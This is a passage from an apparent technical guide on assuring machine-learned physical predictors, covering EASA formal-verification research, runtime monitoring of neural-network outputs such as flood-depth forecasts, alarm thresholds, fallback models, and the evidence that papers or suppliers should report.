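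The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers formal verification a promising way to meet its objectives for machine learning. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) examined how such methods could assess the robustness of trained models, using the prediction of remaining life as a practical case. In its summary of the project, EASA calls for tools that can handle larger models with more inputs.

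EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, which describes a research project that used the report as an input, calls formal methods "efficient means to meet certification objectives" from the agency's AI concept paper. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the concept papers are the basis of the agency's guidance on approving machine learning, but finding practical ways to comply still requires research in several areas. These statements do not make a proof necessary or sufficient for approval.

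An industry certification standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still in development when Kirov described it in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 keynote for Collins Aerospace. Airlines can already use software on the ground to help plan maintenance, but only for tasks that do not affect safety, according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026).

### Monitoring a network in use

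Tests and proofs cover conditions that someone anticipated, and a monitor checks for others while the network is in use. The monitor needs the raw outputs, because clipping hides the size of a violation. A program can save the value that enters a final ReLU, or the distance between the raw and corrected predictions if the network uses a projection. The engineer has to compare these values with those from similar test cases, because even large ones can be harmless. For example, when a network predicts water depth, the ReLU's input can be strongly negative on ground that is safely dry.

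An alarm based on how far a predicted depth falls below zero can be triggered by a single forecast. Its threshold should depend on how many values the network predicts. If errors on dry ground follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the chance of a raw depth below −0.5 m is about 3 in 10 million for each dry polygon. A Forlì forecast contains 142,344 depths, so if every polygon were dry, such a value would appear in about one forecast in 25 on average, even with the network working normally.

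An alarm based on how often impossible predictions occur can detect a slower change, such as a sensor that drifts. Suppose 0.5% of test forecasts contained a raw depth below −0.05 m. Among 1,000 independent forecasts, about 5 would be expected, and 12 or more would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. With one forecast an hour, collecting 1,000 takes six weeks. Consecutive forecasts of the same storm are not independent, so records of past storms give a better threshold than this calculation.

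Besides checking bounds, the monitor can compare the total volume of water with inflow and rain, and flag inputs outside the training range. It can also run the network again with a slightly higher river level to check that the prediction changes in the right direction. At Forlì, this second run would take another 1.7 seconds.

When an alarm sounds, the program can switch to a physical formula or simulation. The original simulation at Forlì takes 55 seconds, so it could replace a suspect 72-hour forecast with little delay. Replacing the whole forecast is safer than replacing single cells, because depths from two models may not add up to the right volume. In a controller, a sudden switch can make the setpoint jump, so the program may need to switch gradually.

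The fallback needs its own checks. The Biasi correlation for critical heat flux gave several negative values, so a program that fell back on it could replace one impossible prediction with another. A formula can also be outside its valid range in the unusual conditions that triggered the alarm.

Predictions can be wrong without violating any of the physical limits that a monitor checks. If a network predicts 0.1 m of water in a street where the true depth is 1.2 m, the prediction is within its bounds and the monitor does not flag it. The monitor therefore also has to compare predictions with measurements, for example from river gauges or water-level sensors in streets. These instruments cover only a few places, and their measurements often arrive after someone has acted on the forecast.

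### What a paper or supplier should report

Showing that a property could be proved gives less assurance than proving it. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* presents an engine-life model with 13 inputs and 333 rules, whose structure would allow a verifier to check bounds and monotonicity. The paper does not run a verifier, and it states that it proves none of these properties.

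NASA (2024) has compiled the kinds of evidence needed for machine-learned components in aircraft. For any network that predicts a physical quantity, a paper or supplier should report at least:

- each physical constraint checked, with its units and tolerance;
- the rate and size of violations in the raw outputs, and the error before and after any correction;
- the number of independent test cases, how they were chosen, and what the rate counts (cells, time steps or whole forecasts);
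- results for boundary cases and for inputs outside the training range;
- for each attempted proof, the exact statement, the input range, the tool and the result, including undecided cases;
- which values the program stores in use, what triggers an alarm, and how often the fallback has replaced the network.
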